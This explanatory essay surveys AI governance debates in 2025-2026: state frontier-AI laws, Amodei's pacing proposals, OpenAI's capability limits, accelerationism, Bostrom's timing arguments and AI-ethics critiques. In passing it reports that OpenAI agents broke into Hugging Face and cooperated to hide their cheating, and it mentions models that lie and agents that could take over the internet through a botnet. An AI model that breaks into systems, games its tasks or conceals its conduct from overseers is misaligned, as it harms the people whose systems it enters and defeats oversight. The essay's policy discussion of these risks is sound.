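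Amodei calls the intended effect a "race to the top". Anthropic publishes its safety methods so that others can copy them, and competition for staff gives rivals a reason to do so. When recruits say they chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after hearing this a few times. He also admits that a company has the most influence over its rivals when it leads, but that taking the lead speeds up the whole field.

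Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports Amodei's argument that rules for frontier AI should be compulsory, as they are for aircraft and medicines, because a single company that ignored voluntary standards could endanger the public.

### State laws and the fight over pre-emption

Supporters of regulation have had most of their success in the states. In August 2024 California's legislature passed State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, which the political arm of the Center for AI Safety had co-sponsored. The bill would have forbidden developers to release a very large model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or a cyberattack causing $500 million of damage. It would also have required developers to have a written safety plan, a way to shut the model down and a yearly outside audit.

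OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Anthropic asked for changes, got some of them, and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He objected that it would regulate models by their size and cost rather than by how people used them. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the law could give the public a false sense of security.

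Wiener returned a year later with SB 53, which relies mainly on disclosure, and Newsom signed it. The largest developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and follow it. They must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model and tell the state about serious safety incidents. They may not punish employees who raise safety concerns. The law gives officials no power to block a dangerous model.

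New York's RAISE Act went through a similar change. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 forbade the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated a version much closer to California's, without that prohibition and with lower fines, and signed it in December 2025. The signed act also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers.

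| | SB 1047 (California) | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 | Took effect in January 2026 | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Developers covered | Those training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, at a cost above $100 million | Those training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations; the main duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue | Large frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue |
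| Power to stop a release | Yes, through a lawsuit by the attorney general | No | No |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Highest fine | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training for a first harmful violation, 30% for later ones | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

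A company that writes its own framework can promise very little. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi notes that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with SB 53 and kept a separate safety policy. Thezvi takes this as a sign that even a willing company will give the state one document and use another "for real". A company has a reason to do this, since the state can fine it for breaking the promises in the official document.

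Opponents of state regulation want Congress to override state AI laws, which is called pre-emption. They argue that companies cannot comply with fifty different sets of rules and still keep ahead of China. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation without creating federal rules to replace it. Amodei attacked the moratorium in the *New York Times*, as Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (2025) recounts, and the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order to hamper the states' efforts, according to The Irish Times' *‘Humanity needs to wake up’ to AI dangers, says Anthropic chief* (2026). The order directed the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court, but a president cannot repeal those laws alone.

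The dispute is still unresolved as of December 2026. Newer proposals offer some federal regulation in exchange for pre-empting state laws, so the argument is now largely about whether federal rules should be a minimum or a maximum. Amodei wants a minimum, with states free to go further in most areas. He also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they obeyed every federal rule. thezvi agrees with him about frontier models but would accept a single national rule on matters such as deepfakes and content labels. California and New York can keep their laws until Congress acts or a court strikes them down.

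### The employees' letter

None of these state laws limits how fast companies improve their models. In late July 2026, employees of the leading companies signed an open letter about the pace of AI development, *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. Competition discourages each company and each country from slowing down alone, and nobody yet has the tools to slow them all down together. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

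The employees who signed the letter did not ask anyone to slow down yet, and signing committed neither them nor their companies to anything. thezvi argues in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that this wording made the letter acceptable to people with very different views of the danger. Dean Ball of OpenAI, for example, said he did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary but thought it would be negligent to have no plan for one.

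The letter had 1,171 signatures within days and later passed 1,300. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI laboratory and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. Metz and Ghaffary note in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt* that it appeared days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

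The signatories were senior but few. As of 28 July, 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, as had 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's, according to a count that used LinkedIn to estimate the size of each workforce. Those who did not sign may have disagreed or may not have seen the letter in time, so the count is weak evidence of what most employees believe.

### Amodei's two essays

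Amodei went further than the letter in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026. He wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly, though he did not call for them to stop training models. He thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time could not act on their own or deceive anyone to a significant degree. Studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Current models can do both, so researchers could learn a great deal from them in an extra year or two.

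Two developments changed his mind. The first was that AI had begun to speed up the creation of its own successors. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* cites an estimate by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on clearly specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR attributed much of the increase to help from AI. The second development was the Hugging Face break-in. Amodei worries that in six to twelve months, a more capable group of agents with equally bad goals could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

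The September essay sets out three steps, but Anthropic committed itself only to the first:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Outside experts get continuing access to the company, much like employees. They check whether it keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as the finished models.
2. **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law makes such agreements difficult.
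3. **Global coordination.** The United States and its allies seek agreements with authoritarian governments, while keeping their restrictions on selling advanced chips to China.

Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and OpenAI's Sam Altman supported the plan, while Trump and the Chinese government rejected it, and that Altman promised to admit evaluators, as Anthropic had. OpenAI's promise is some evidence for the race to the top, since it followed Anthropic's so closely. But thezvi reports that the companies have let evaluators in without giving them the full access an employee has, partly to protect trade secrets.

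In the second essay, on 30 November, Amodei outlined a law that would cover frontier companies but not smaller ones. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using it internally, since a model can do harm before its public release. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine models for dangers such as help with biological weapons and loss of human control. Regulators could block the training, internal use or release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. Every frontier company would have to accept embedded evaluators.

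The law would also impose two kinds of speed limit. After a company made a much more capable model, it would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to develop the next one, and an agency could extend the wait. Safety research would be exempt. The agency would set capability thresholds, and no company could train or deploy a model beyond one unless its safety measures had improved to match. Amodei prefers these thresholds to limits on computing power like those in MIRI's plan, but he doesn't propose values for them.

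A regulator with these powers could stop a dangerous training run, as one could under a ban. The two approaches differ mainly when nobody knows whether a model is safe enough. Under MIRI's plan, development would stay frozen until researchers had solved the problem. Amodei's law would let it continue unless officials judged the risk unacceptable or a model crossed a threshold, so much would depend on the quality of their tests.

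Anthropic also took voluntary steps, which Amodei described as experiments rather than permanent commitments. It delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment, and said it would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by then. It promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making later ones more capable. It also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work.

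Outsiders cannot easily check these claims. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training schedule, and that the company alone decides when its safety work is good enough. Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October filing to sell shares, so the November announcement was less new than it looked. The post still accepts that a delay took place, because a false statement in such a filing carries legal risk.

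### OpenAI's proposed limits

Hours after Amodei's second essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future*. They want AI companies to agree on limits to how far a superintelligence may exceed human ability. The limits could rise as safety methods improved and as people became more capable. Before passing each limit, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient.

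The two men would apply these limits even to an AI with exactly the goals its makers intended. Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’* quotes their reason: "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". Amodei's thresholds are instead meant to make a company's safety measures keep up with its models. OpenAI is therefore closer in one respect to people who want a ban, since it treats extreme intelligence as a danger in itself.

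Companies would need a common way to measure capability. OpenAI suggests perplexity, alongside other tests. A language model assigns a probability to each word that might come next in a text, and perplexity measures how badly it predicts the words that do. For a text of *N* words, the formula is

perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*N*), with *n* = *N*,

where each *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct word. If it gave every correct word a probability of one in ten, its perplexity would be 10. A better model has a lower score.

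The measure has serious weaknesses as a basis for rules. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledged two of them: different companies' scores are hard to compare, and perplexity misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Two models could therefore have the same score even if one was much better at solving problems.

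OpenAI's proposal commits the company to very little so far. The company promised to publish its perplexity scores over time, and said it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control of the future. But it did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed, what would happen if they didn't, or what specific role governments would have. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September to work on safety. It complained that it was making such decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards.

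### Are these companies driving the race?

Many people who want a halt think Anthropic and OpenAI are making the danger worse. *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025) describes a debate in which the commentator Liron Shapira accepted that Anthropic's staff were sincere but still called the company one of the worst offenders, because a firm known for its caution makes it seem acceptable for anybody to build AI. His opponent, the YouTuber Rob Miles, replied that Anthropic was well placed to handle the safety problem, but agreed that it would be better if nobody were advancing towards superintelligence.

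thezvi objects to the race to the top itself. Anthropic encourages its rivals to adopt better safety practices, but it also encourages them to build superintelligence sooner. If even the best company's practices are inadequate, that is a bad exchange. Amodei concedes that a company can set a good example from second place, though with less force, so Anthropic could try to influence its rivals without pushing the frontier forward. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic's AI apocalypse warning is much too weak*, draws attention to another of his admissions, that researchers understand only "a tiny fraction" of what happens inside their models.

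The training delay is the clearest example of what one company can do alone. Amodei called the six-week delay substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But it covers only one stage at one company while competitors carry on, so it may barely slow the field. After the announcement, Representative Greg Casar renewed his call for a ban and wrote that "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better," according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

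Amodei also wants laws, though not a ban. Until such laws exist, he argues, a frontier company should keep building, because withdrawing would leave the field to less careful developers and authoritarian states. That argument is persuasive only if Anthropic improves its rivals' behaviour more than it hastens their progress, and nobody has measured either effect.

thezvi wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if China and every other relevant country joined it. If he would, he and MIRI disagree mainly about what governments can achieve. If he would not, his case depends on AI's benefits and on his belief that companies can learn to build it safely as they go. The newsletter finds no explanation in his second essay for why he believes that, or for why he expects Anthropic to notice in time if he is wrong.

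## The case for building faster

Accelerationists agree with Amodei that AI could bring enormous benefits, but they think a slowdown would do more harm than the technology. Some argue from physics, and others from medicine, economics or rivalry with China. The arguments from physics gave the movement its name and early following, but the practical ones have had far more influence on governments.

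### The physics of effective accelerationism

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, began in May 2022 with a Twitter post by someone calling himself Beff Jezos, after the founder of Amazon. The movement's name mocks effective altruism. Few people knew then that Jezos was Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked at Google. He set out his reasoning that year in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*.

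Verdon starts from dissipative adaptation, a hypothesis by the physicist Jeremy England. Free energy is energy that can do useful work, such as sunlight or the chemical energy in food. England proposed that when free energy flows steadily through a collection of molecules, they may settle into arrangements that are good at absorbing it and giving it off as heat. Verdon concludes that the universe favours futures in which matter captures more free energy. Life fits this pattern because a cell that copies itself becomes two cells that consume energy. Intelligence fits too, because it helps living things find food and other resources much faster than evolution alone could.

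He then extends the idea to companies and states, which he sees as "meta-organisms" that compete for resources. In a market, resources mostly go to those that provide something useful. Verdon therefore regards capitalism as a form of intelligence, through which a civilisation finds energy and uses it to grow. AI would continue the process. He has no particular loyalty to biological life, and expects that intelligence will need non-biological bodies to spread to the stars.

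Verdon argues against steering or slowing AI by citing a result from genetics, Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection. As he states it, the average fitness of a population rises at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness among its members. By analogy, he argues, a society that allows many kinds of companies and experiments should adapt faster than one that allows few, and regulation reduces that variety. He adds that regulators rely on simple models and incomplete information, and that their mistakes affect everyone they regulate. He would let people discover what a new technology is good for through the market.

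Even if the physics is right, it describes only what tends to happen. To conclude anything about what people should do, Verdon also needs a claim about what is good. A commenter on Beff's notes imagined a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because the "will of the universe" is for her nutrients to return to the soil. The doctor may be right about where the nutrients will go, but that is no reason to let her die. Verdon could answer that more intelligence and consciousness are good in themselves. His conclusion would then depend on that value rather than on thermodynamics, and people who care mainly about human beings could reject it.

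The physics is also a poor guide to which futures to want. A superintelligence that killed everyone and covered the planet in power stations would capture more free energy than humanity does. Verdon replies that conscious forms of intelligence will outcompete unconscious ones, so machines with no inner life will not dominate the future. He offers no evidence for this, and a conscious machine could still kill people. The comparison with natural selection is also weak, because selection improves a population when some members fail and others survive, so it cannot help a population that dies out all at once.

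The economic claim that markets often use scattered knowledge better than officials do is easier to defend, and many economists would accept it without the thermodynamic argument. It is a good reason not to let a ministry design products, but it is less useful for dealing with dangers, such as pollution, to people outside the transaction.

The founders were also more moderate than their slogans. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* notes that Verdon and another pseudonymous founder, Bayeslord, repeatedly said they supported work on aligning AI with human welfare. They objected to letting fear direct the technology's development.

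### The Techno-Optimist Manifesto

Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm invests in AI companies, gave the movement a more conventional economic argument in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023). He names Beff Jezos and Bayeslord first among the "patron saints" of his outlook but makes little use of their physics. He argues that growth can come only from more people, more natural resources or better technology, and that only technology can sustain it because rich countries are losing population and natural resources are limited. He also cites the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that inventors keep only about 2% of the value their inventions create, while everyone else gets the rest.

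Andreessen is more attached to humanity than Verdon. He insists that machines work for people and that people will always be their masters. But he gives no technical reason why people would remain in control of a superintelligence, and this is the main point that advocates of a pause dispute.

His list of enemies includes "existential risk", "trust and safety" and "tech ethics", so he rejects both people who fear extinction and people who study present harms. He also attacks the precautionary principle, the idea that society should hold back a technology that might be dangerous until someone shows it is safe. His main example is nuclear power, where he thinks excessive caution stopped countries from building reactors that could have supplied abundant clean energy. The example shows that caution can do harm, because the coal power stations used instead killed people through air pollution.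 But engineers can learn from a reactor accident, and campaigners for a halt don't expect a second chance with superintelligence.

The manifesto's best-known claim is that any slowdown in AI will lead to deaths, and that letting people die whom AI could have saved is "a form of murder". In a reply that month, Fortune (2023) asked whether anyone was seriously calling for slower AI in medicine, and how Andreessen viewed the lives AI might end. The first objection still has some force. MIRI's proposed halt would spare existing models and some specialised systems, so the only lives lost to it would be those that these systems could not save. Answering the second objection requires comparing the number of lives faster AI might save with the number it might end.

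### What a year of delay costs

The following calculation is an illustration with round numbers. About 60 million people die each year, out of a world population of 8 billion. Suppose that superintelligence would prevent every one of those deaths, and that governments delay it for a year to make it safer. The delay costs 60 million lives, while extinction would cost 8 billion. The delay therefore breaks even if it lowers the chance of extinction by

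60 million ÷ 8 billion = 0.0075, or 0.75 percentage points.

The answer changes a lot if AI would prevent only a tenth of deaths, or if future people count. The last row of the table assumes 130 million births a year for the next thousand years and weights each of those people the same as someone alive today.

| Assumption | Lives lost to a one-year delay | Lives lost to extinction | Cut in extinction risk needed to break even |
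|---|---|---|---|
| AI would prevent every death | 60 million | 8 billion | 0.75 percentage points |
| AI would prevent a tenth of deaths | 6 million | 8 billion | 0.075 percentage points |
| AI would prevent every death, and a thousand years of births also count | 60 million | 138 billion | About 0.04 percentage points |

Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 10%, and thinks a year of safety research would remove a tenth of it, expects a delay to cut the risk by one percentage point. That person should favour the delay in every row. If the starting risk is only 1%, the same research cuts it by 0.1 points, which is enough to justify the delay in the second and third rows but not the first. These calculations assume that the delay doesn't make AI more dangerous, for example by handing the lead to a less careful developer.

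Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* did much to spread the fear of extinction, has made the most careful case for building superintelligence quickly. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient, and rejects the common comparison with Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence might cure most causes of death, including old age.

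He counts years of life rather than lives. Without superintelligence, he assumes, the average person has 40 years left. With it, medicine could keep everyone's risk of dying as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which would give a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone, building it immediately raises life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

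which is true for any *x* below about 97%. If the new medicine added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

That comparison leaves out the option of waiting for better safety research, so Bostrom builds a second model. People die at a yearly rate *m*₀ = 1/40 before the launch and *m*₁ = 1/1,400 after it, while research steadily reduces the risk of catastrophe at a yearly rate *r*. His formula for the best launch date amounts to waiting until the risk has fallen to

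(*m*₀ − *m*₁) ÷ (*m*₀ + *r*).

If research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, *r* is about 0.105 and this comes to 19%. With a starting risk of 20%, people should wait about eight months and then accept a 19% chance that everyone dies. With a starting risk of 50%, they should wait about nine years.

These short waits depend heavily on the model's simplified death rate of 1/40 a year, which means 200 million deaths a year, more than three times the number implied by Bostrom's own daily figure. Real deaths are concentrated in old age, so fewer people would die in the first years of a delay than the model assumes. With the actual death rate of about 0.75% a year, the same formula would justify waiting until the risk falls to about 6%. If the risk started at 20%, that would mean a delay of roughly a decade.

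In Bostrom's later models, the pace of safety research can change. He expects the fastest progress just after developers have a system capable enough to be dangerous, because researchers can then test that system directly. He therefore recommends being "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means moving quickly towards that point and then pausing for some months or a few years before full deployment.

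Bostrom worries about some kinds of pause more than others. A government moratorium might exempt national security and so push AI work into the military, or it might never end. A pause that came too early could look pointless and make people unwilling to try again. He prefers that the leading company use some of its lead to work on safety, since this kind of pause ends when a competitor catches up. Anthropic's six-week delay was a small example, though it came before the stage when he thinks pausing helps most.

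*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* considers only the interests of people already alive. The Swedish mathematician Haggstrom, who has long admired Bostrom, objects in his reply, *Full speed ahead!*, that this leaves out everyone who might live later. In 2013 Bostrom wrote that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point was worth at least a hundred million lives. That is more than the 60 million who die in a year, so on his earlier view almost any gain in safety would justify a year's delay. One defence of the paper, in the discussion under its LessWrong version, is that ethics may be complicated enough to need studying one part at a time. That is a fair reason to write the paper but a poor reason to base policy on it, and Bostrom says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

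Haggstrom also doubts that ordinary people would accept a large risk of dying soon in exchange for a chance of living for centuries. He thinks nobody should build a superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. Bostrom does not discuss consent, but he points out that people's interests differ. The old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so an early launch suits them better than it suits the young and comfortable.

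Haggstrom worries that the paper will encourage company leaders to hurry. One such leader, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, discussed it in his newsletter in February, under a heading that sums up its message as "we should go for it" (Clark (2026), in *Import AI 445*).

### Losing to China

Bostrom mostly writes as if humanity could choose a launch date together, but President Trump sees a race between two countries. He wrote "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" in September 2026, according to RedState's *Trump* (2026). Andreessen similarly argued in his manifesto that democracies with weak technology lose to their autocratic rivals.

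Dossier, a newsletter hostile to the AI safety movement, argues that a military does not win by slowing its own progress and hoping that its adversary will do the same. This is a serious objection to a halt by the United States alone, but it has much less force against a treaty that also binds China, if governments can achieve one.

Trump has also told CBS that "China has no guardrails" (Financial Express, *'China has no guardrails'*). That is wrong. Since 2023 China has required companies to pass security assessments and register with the authorities before they offer many kinds of chatbot to the public. But those rules mostly concern political content and social stability, and do little to prevent people from losing control of AI.

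Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump Frames Unregulated AI as a Way to Keep Ahead of China* (2026), by a scholar of technology and international relations, argues that slower development in the United States would slow China down too. This is plausible to the extent that Chinese companies build on American advances, but they would probably still close some of the gap, because catching up is easier than leading.

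The same article makes the more basic objection that AI systems which escape control threaten the United States more than a Chinese advance does. A country gains nothing by being first to build a system it cannot control. Trump's slogan is based on the assumption that the winner keeps control. People who think this is likely have good reason to fear coming second, but those who think loss of control is likely see the race itself as the danger.

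### Many AIs instead of a few

Verdon's preference for variety also supports a safety argument. If one company or government had the only superintelligence, nothing could counter it if its owner abused it or its makers had made a mistake. Many AIs of similar strength could watch and counter one another, much as rival states and companies do. Dossier reports that companies including Nvidia, Palantir, Microsoft, Meta and IBM urged Congress in 2026 not to impose blanket restrictions on open-weight frontier models, which anyone can download and run.

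This argument is strong on concentrated power, which even MIRI's treaty designers accept as a danger of their own plan, but weaker on loss of control. Competing AIs protect people only if some of them reliably want what people want, and nobody yet knows how to guarantee that for even one AI. AIs with other goals might cooperate at humanity's expense. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face cooperated to hide their cheating, but they all came from one company, so their behavior is weak evidence of how AIs from rival companies would act.

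Outnumbering attackers also helps defenders less where attack is easier than defence. Someone who releases an engineered virus has to succeed only once, while everyone else has to detect the virus, then develop and distribute a vaccine in time. Computer security is more favourable to the accelerationists' argument, because defenders can use AI to find and repair flaws before attackers exploit them. In either case, nobody can recall an open-weight model that turns out to be dangerous.

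Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed a variant in 2023 that deals with part of this problem. He calls it d/acc, with the "d" standing for "defensive", "decentralised" and "democratic". He wants to speed up technologies that protect people more than they threaten them, such as vaccines, air filters and secure software, and to be more careful about superintelligence. He shares Verdon's distrust of central power, but in 2025 he suggested that governments should be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90% or more for a year or two at a critical moment. That puts him closer to PauseAI than to Verdon. The difficulty is that many technologies can both protect and threaten people. An AI that finds software flaws for defenders to fix can also find them for attackers.

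### Is there a technical basis for the warnings?

Shyam Sankar is the chief technology officer of Palantir, which sells data and AI software to the US military. In a Fox News interview in September 2026, he called the belief that AI will end humanity "a religion, a cult-like belief, a doomsday cult". He said that effective altruism dominates the AI laboratories and has predicted extinction since the early 2000s, before "AI was a thing". He concluded that its prophecies have no basis in how the technology works (Townhall, 2026).

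Sankar's history is partly wrong. Effective altruism did not yet exist as a movement in the early 2000s, and the warnings of that time came from Yudkowsky and his institute. Sankar is right that the argument is older than today's models and that effective altruists later paid for much of the work on it. But a prediction made before the evidence arrives can still be correct, and researchers can now compare this one with real systems. Current models' lies and July's break-in are consistent with the prediction, although nobody has shown that a model has lasting goals of its own that conflict with human survival. This evidence gives the warnings some technical support, but it isn't enough to calculate a probability of extinction.

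Townhall also asserts that most people who demand panic cannot explain what the technology can do. That hardly seems to apply to Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic. His job makes his estimate of more than 10% worth taking seriously, though it is still a judgement. Sankar would presumably reply that Hubinger shares the ideology, but he could say that about any worried researcher, whatever the evidence.

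Townhall proposes enforcing existing laws against fraud, hacking and discrimination, and adding narrow safeguards where they are missing. This suits harms that happen often enough for courts to punish offenders and deter others, but it could not deal with human extinction, because no one would be left to enforce the law.

### From Twitter to the White House

The movement grew quickly in 2023. Andreessen, Garry Tan of the start-up incubator Y Combinator and other well-known technologists backed it, and some supporters added "e/acc" to their names online. They called their opponents "decels", short for decelerationists. The New Atlantis cites an informal Twitter poll in which supporters split about evenly between left and right. Timnit Gebru, who includes accelerationism in her critique of the ideologies she calls TESCREAL, described the founders as "absolutely bonkers". The musician Grimes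 warned them that their tone was frightening non-profits into lobbying for regulation.

In December 2023 Forbes identified Verdon as Beff Jezos, with the help of voice-matching software. Many people who disliked his views condemned the magazine for it. Verdon confirmed his identity and used the attention to promote his AI hardware start-up, Extropic. He therefore has a financial interest in rapid AI development, as Andreessen does.

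By 2026 the e/acc label had almost disappeared from X and from technology podcasts. One explanation is that the movement succeeded, and enthusiasm for AI was no longer distinctive once AI became an ordinary part of work and business. Another is that people began to associate AI with lost jobs and mediocre products, which made boundless optimism harder to sustain.

The White House had meanwhile taken up the movement's main policy aim. When Trump returned to office in 2025, he revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI oversight and did not issue a fuller order of his own until June 2026, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). Companies and investors were also spending heavily on elections through Leading the Future, a super PAC that opposes strict AI rules.

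It is hard to tell how much credit e/acc deserves for Trump's accelerationism. In *I am the Hoax Buster*, Basu (2026) calls him an accelerationist "from the start" and attributes this to the race with China, the building of data centres, the rising stock market and the attention of technology executives. None of these reasons depends on e/acc's theory of thermodynamics. Trump's administration has also intervened in the industry. In June 2026 it blocked foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced models on national security grounds, which is the kind of control from above that Verdon's notes reject.

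### The backlash of September 2026

Jacob Coxon's resignation and Amodei's call for a slower pace, four days apart, angered people close to the administration. Basu reports that David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, and his fellow hosts of the *All-In* podcast suggested the alarm was a coordinated "psyop" tied to the elections. Sacks had already blamed such fears on a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex".

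Trump's first response was fairly mild. In Ireland on 13 September, he told reporters "We can put guardrails", but complained of "negative forces" who warned of things that would never happen (Associated Press' *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026)). The next day he wrote online that the idea of AI destroying humanity was a "HOAX", and that a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres pleased only China. He added that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and intelligent president.

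That day Trump also called Jensen Huang, who was speaking on stage at a conference in Los Angeles. Huang is the chief executive of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that developers use to train AI. Trump assured the audience over speakerphone that robots would not take over. ABC News reports that the two men agreed there was too much alarm about AI.

Vice President JD Vance distrusted the AI companies more than he defended the technology. The New Republic's *Trump and JD Vance Completely Shut Down Calls for AI Guardrails* reports that he found it strange that they were begging the government to regulate them and suspected "a Trojan horse". This is a version of the charge that the companies want regulatory capture. Trump, by contrast, asked why any industry would request rules that could bankrupt it. The two objections conflict, because rules that ruined the leading companies would not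 protect them from competitors.

Later that week Vance compared the heads of AI companies to Victor Frankenstein. "If you're building Frankenstein, stop," he said, and if it was too late for that, they should build defences. Campaigners have demanded a halt for years, but Vance rejected the international controls they think it requires and left the decision with companies that say they cannot stop alone. Salon's *Vance's "Frankenstein" AI defense is a blueprint for 2028* (2026) concludes that he differed from Trump in tone rather than substance.

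Trump softened his position after Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. He told CBS that he did not "mind guardrails" and was open to working with Democrats on them, as long as they did not put the United States in "a deep second position" behind China. He did not say which safeguards he meant, according to The Indian Express' *US President Donald Trump says AI risks can be managed*.

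On 19 November, at a summit of Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, Trump described superintelligence, his administration's name for AI, as "almost completely good" but with "some bad elements" that needed careful management. In the same speech, he said the United States opposed any form of "globalist regulation" and would not allow it (Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026)). MIRI's treaty and the last step of Amodei's plan both need an agreement between Washington and Beijing, so neither can go ahead while he maintains that position.

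## The case for putting present harms first

Many researchers who distrust the extinction warnings want more regulation of AI. Most of them work in AI ethics, the field that studies discrimination, labour, surveillance and power. They think governments should deal first with the harm that AI systems and the companies and agencies using them already cause.

### Harms that have already happened

In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams outside his home, in front of his wife and two young daughters, on suspicion of stealing five watches from a shop. Face recognition software had matched a blurry image from the shop's security camera to his old driving licence photo. The match was wrong, and he spent about 30 hours in custody. Williams is Black, and a US government test in 2019 found that many such programs misidentified Black and Asian people more often than white people. In 2024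 the city paid him $300,000 and agreed that its officers would no longer arrest anyone based solely on a face recognition match.

The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused an estimated 26,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud between 2005 and 2019, and ordered many of them to repay tens of thousands of euros. From 2013 it used a self-learning program to pick out applications for officials to investigate, and the program counted the lack of Dutch citizenship as a risk factor. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. Software was only part of the cause. A harsh law let the authority reclaim a whole year's benefit over a small mistake, and the false accusations began years before the program was introduced.

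Some harms happen while companies make the models. Workers in Kenya read and labelled descriptions of child abuse, murder and torture so that OpenAI could train a filter for ChatGPT. *Time* magazine reported in January 2023 that an outsourcing firm employed them for take-home pay of roughly $1.32 to $2 an hour. Those who spoke to the magazine said the work had scarred them.

*What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (Luccioni and LaCroix, 2026) gives more recent examples. US employers blamed AI for more than 100,000 job cuts in 2026. Lawsuits allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions that ended in suicides and killings. Elon Musk's company xAI powered a data centre with on-site gas turbines, which led to protests and legal action over pollution. The lawsuits are undecided, and employers may have blamed AI for cuts they would have made anyway.

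These cases involve technologies as different as a face matcher, a fraud score and a chatbot. The linguist Emily Bender argues that "artificial intelligence" does not refer to a coherent set of technologies (Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*). Luccioni and LaCroix therefore want people to name the system they mean. For example, a large language model and a small statistical program can both help detect breast cancer, but the language model uses vastly more energy.

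### What the critics want

Bender and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru made much of their case before ChatGPT existed. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), they and their colleagues warned that ever larger language models use a lot of energy, absorb prejudices from unchecked text, and produce fluent sentences that readers mistake for a sign of understanding. Gebru lost her job at Google in a dispute over the paper.

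When the Future of Life Institute's letter of March 2023 cited that paper in support of a pause, its writers objected. DAIR (2023), the research institute Gebru founded after leaving Google, published their reply within days. They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks for synthetic media, which they had suggested themselves. But they said the letter ignored exploited workers, stolen data, the flood of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few companies. They wrote that responsibility lies "not with the artifacts but with their builders".

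They asked for laws that would make companies disclose their training data and model designs, tell people when they are looking at synthetic media, and take responsibility for what their products produce. They also wanted the people most affected to help make decisions, including migrants under automated surveillance, artists, gig workers and workers who filter disturbing text. They rejected the idea that society must adapt to an AI race and can choose only its speed. Campaigners for a halt also reject this idea, but for a different reason.

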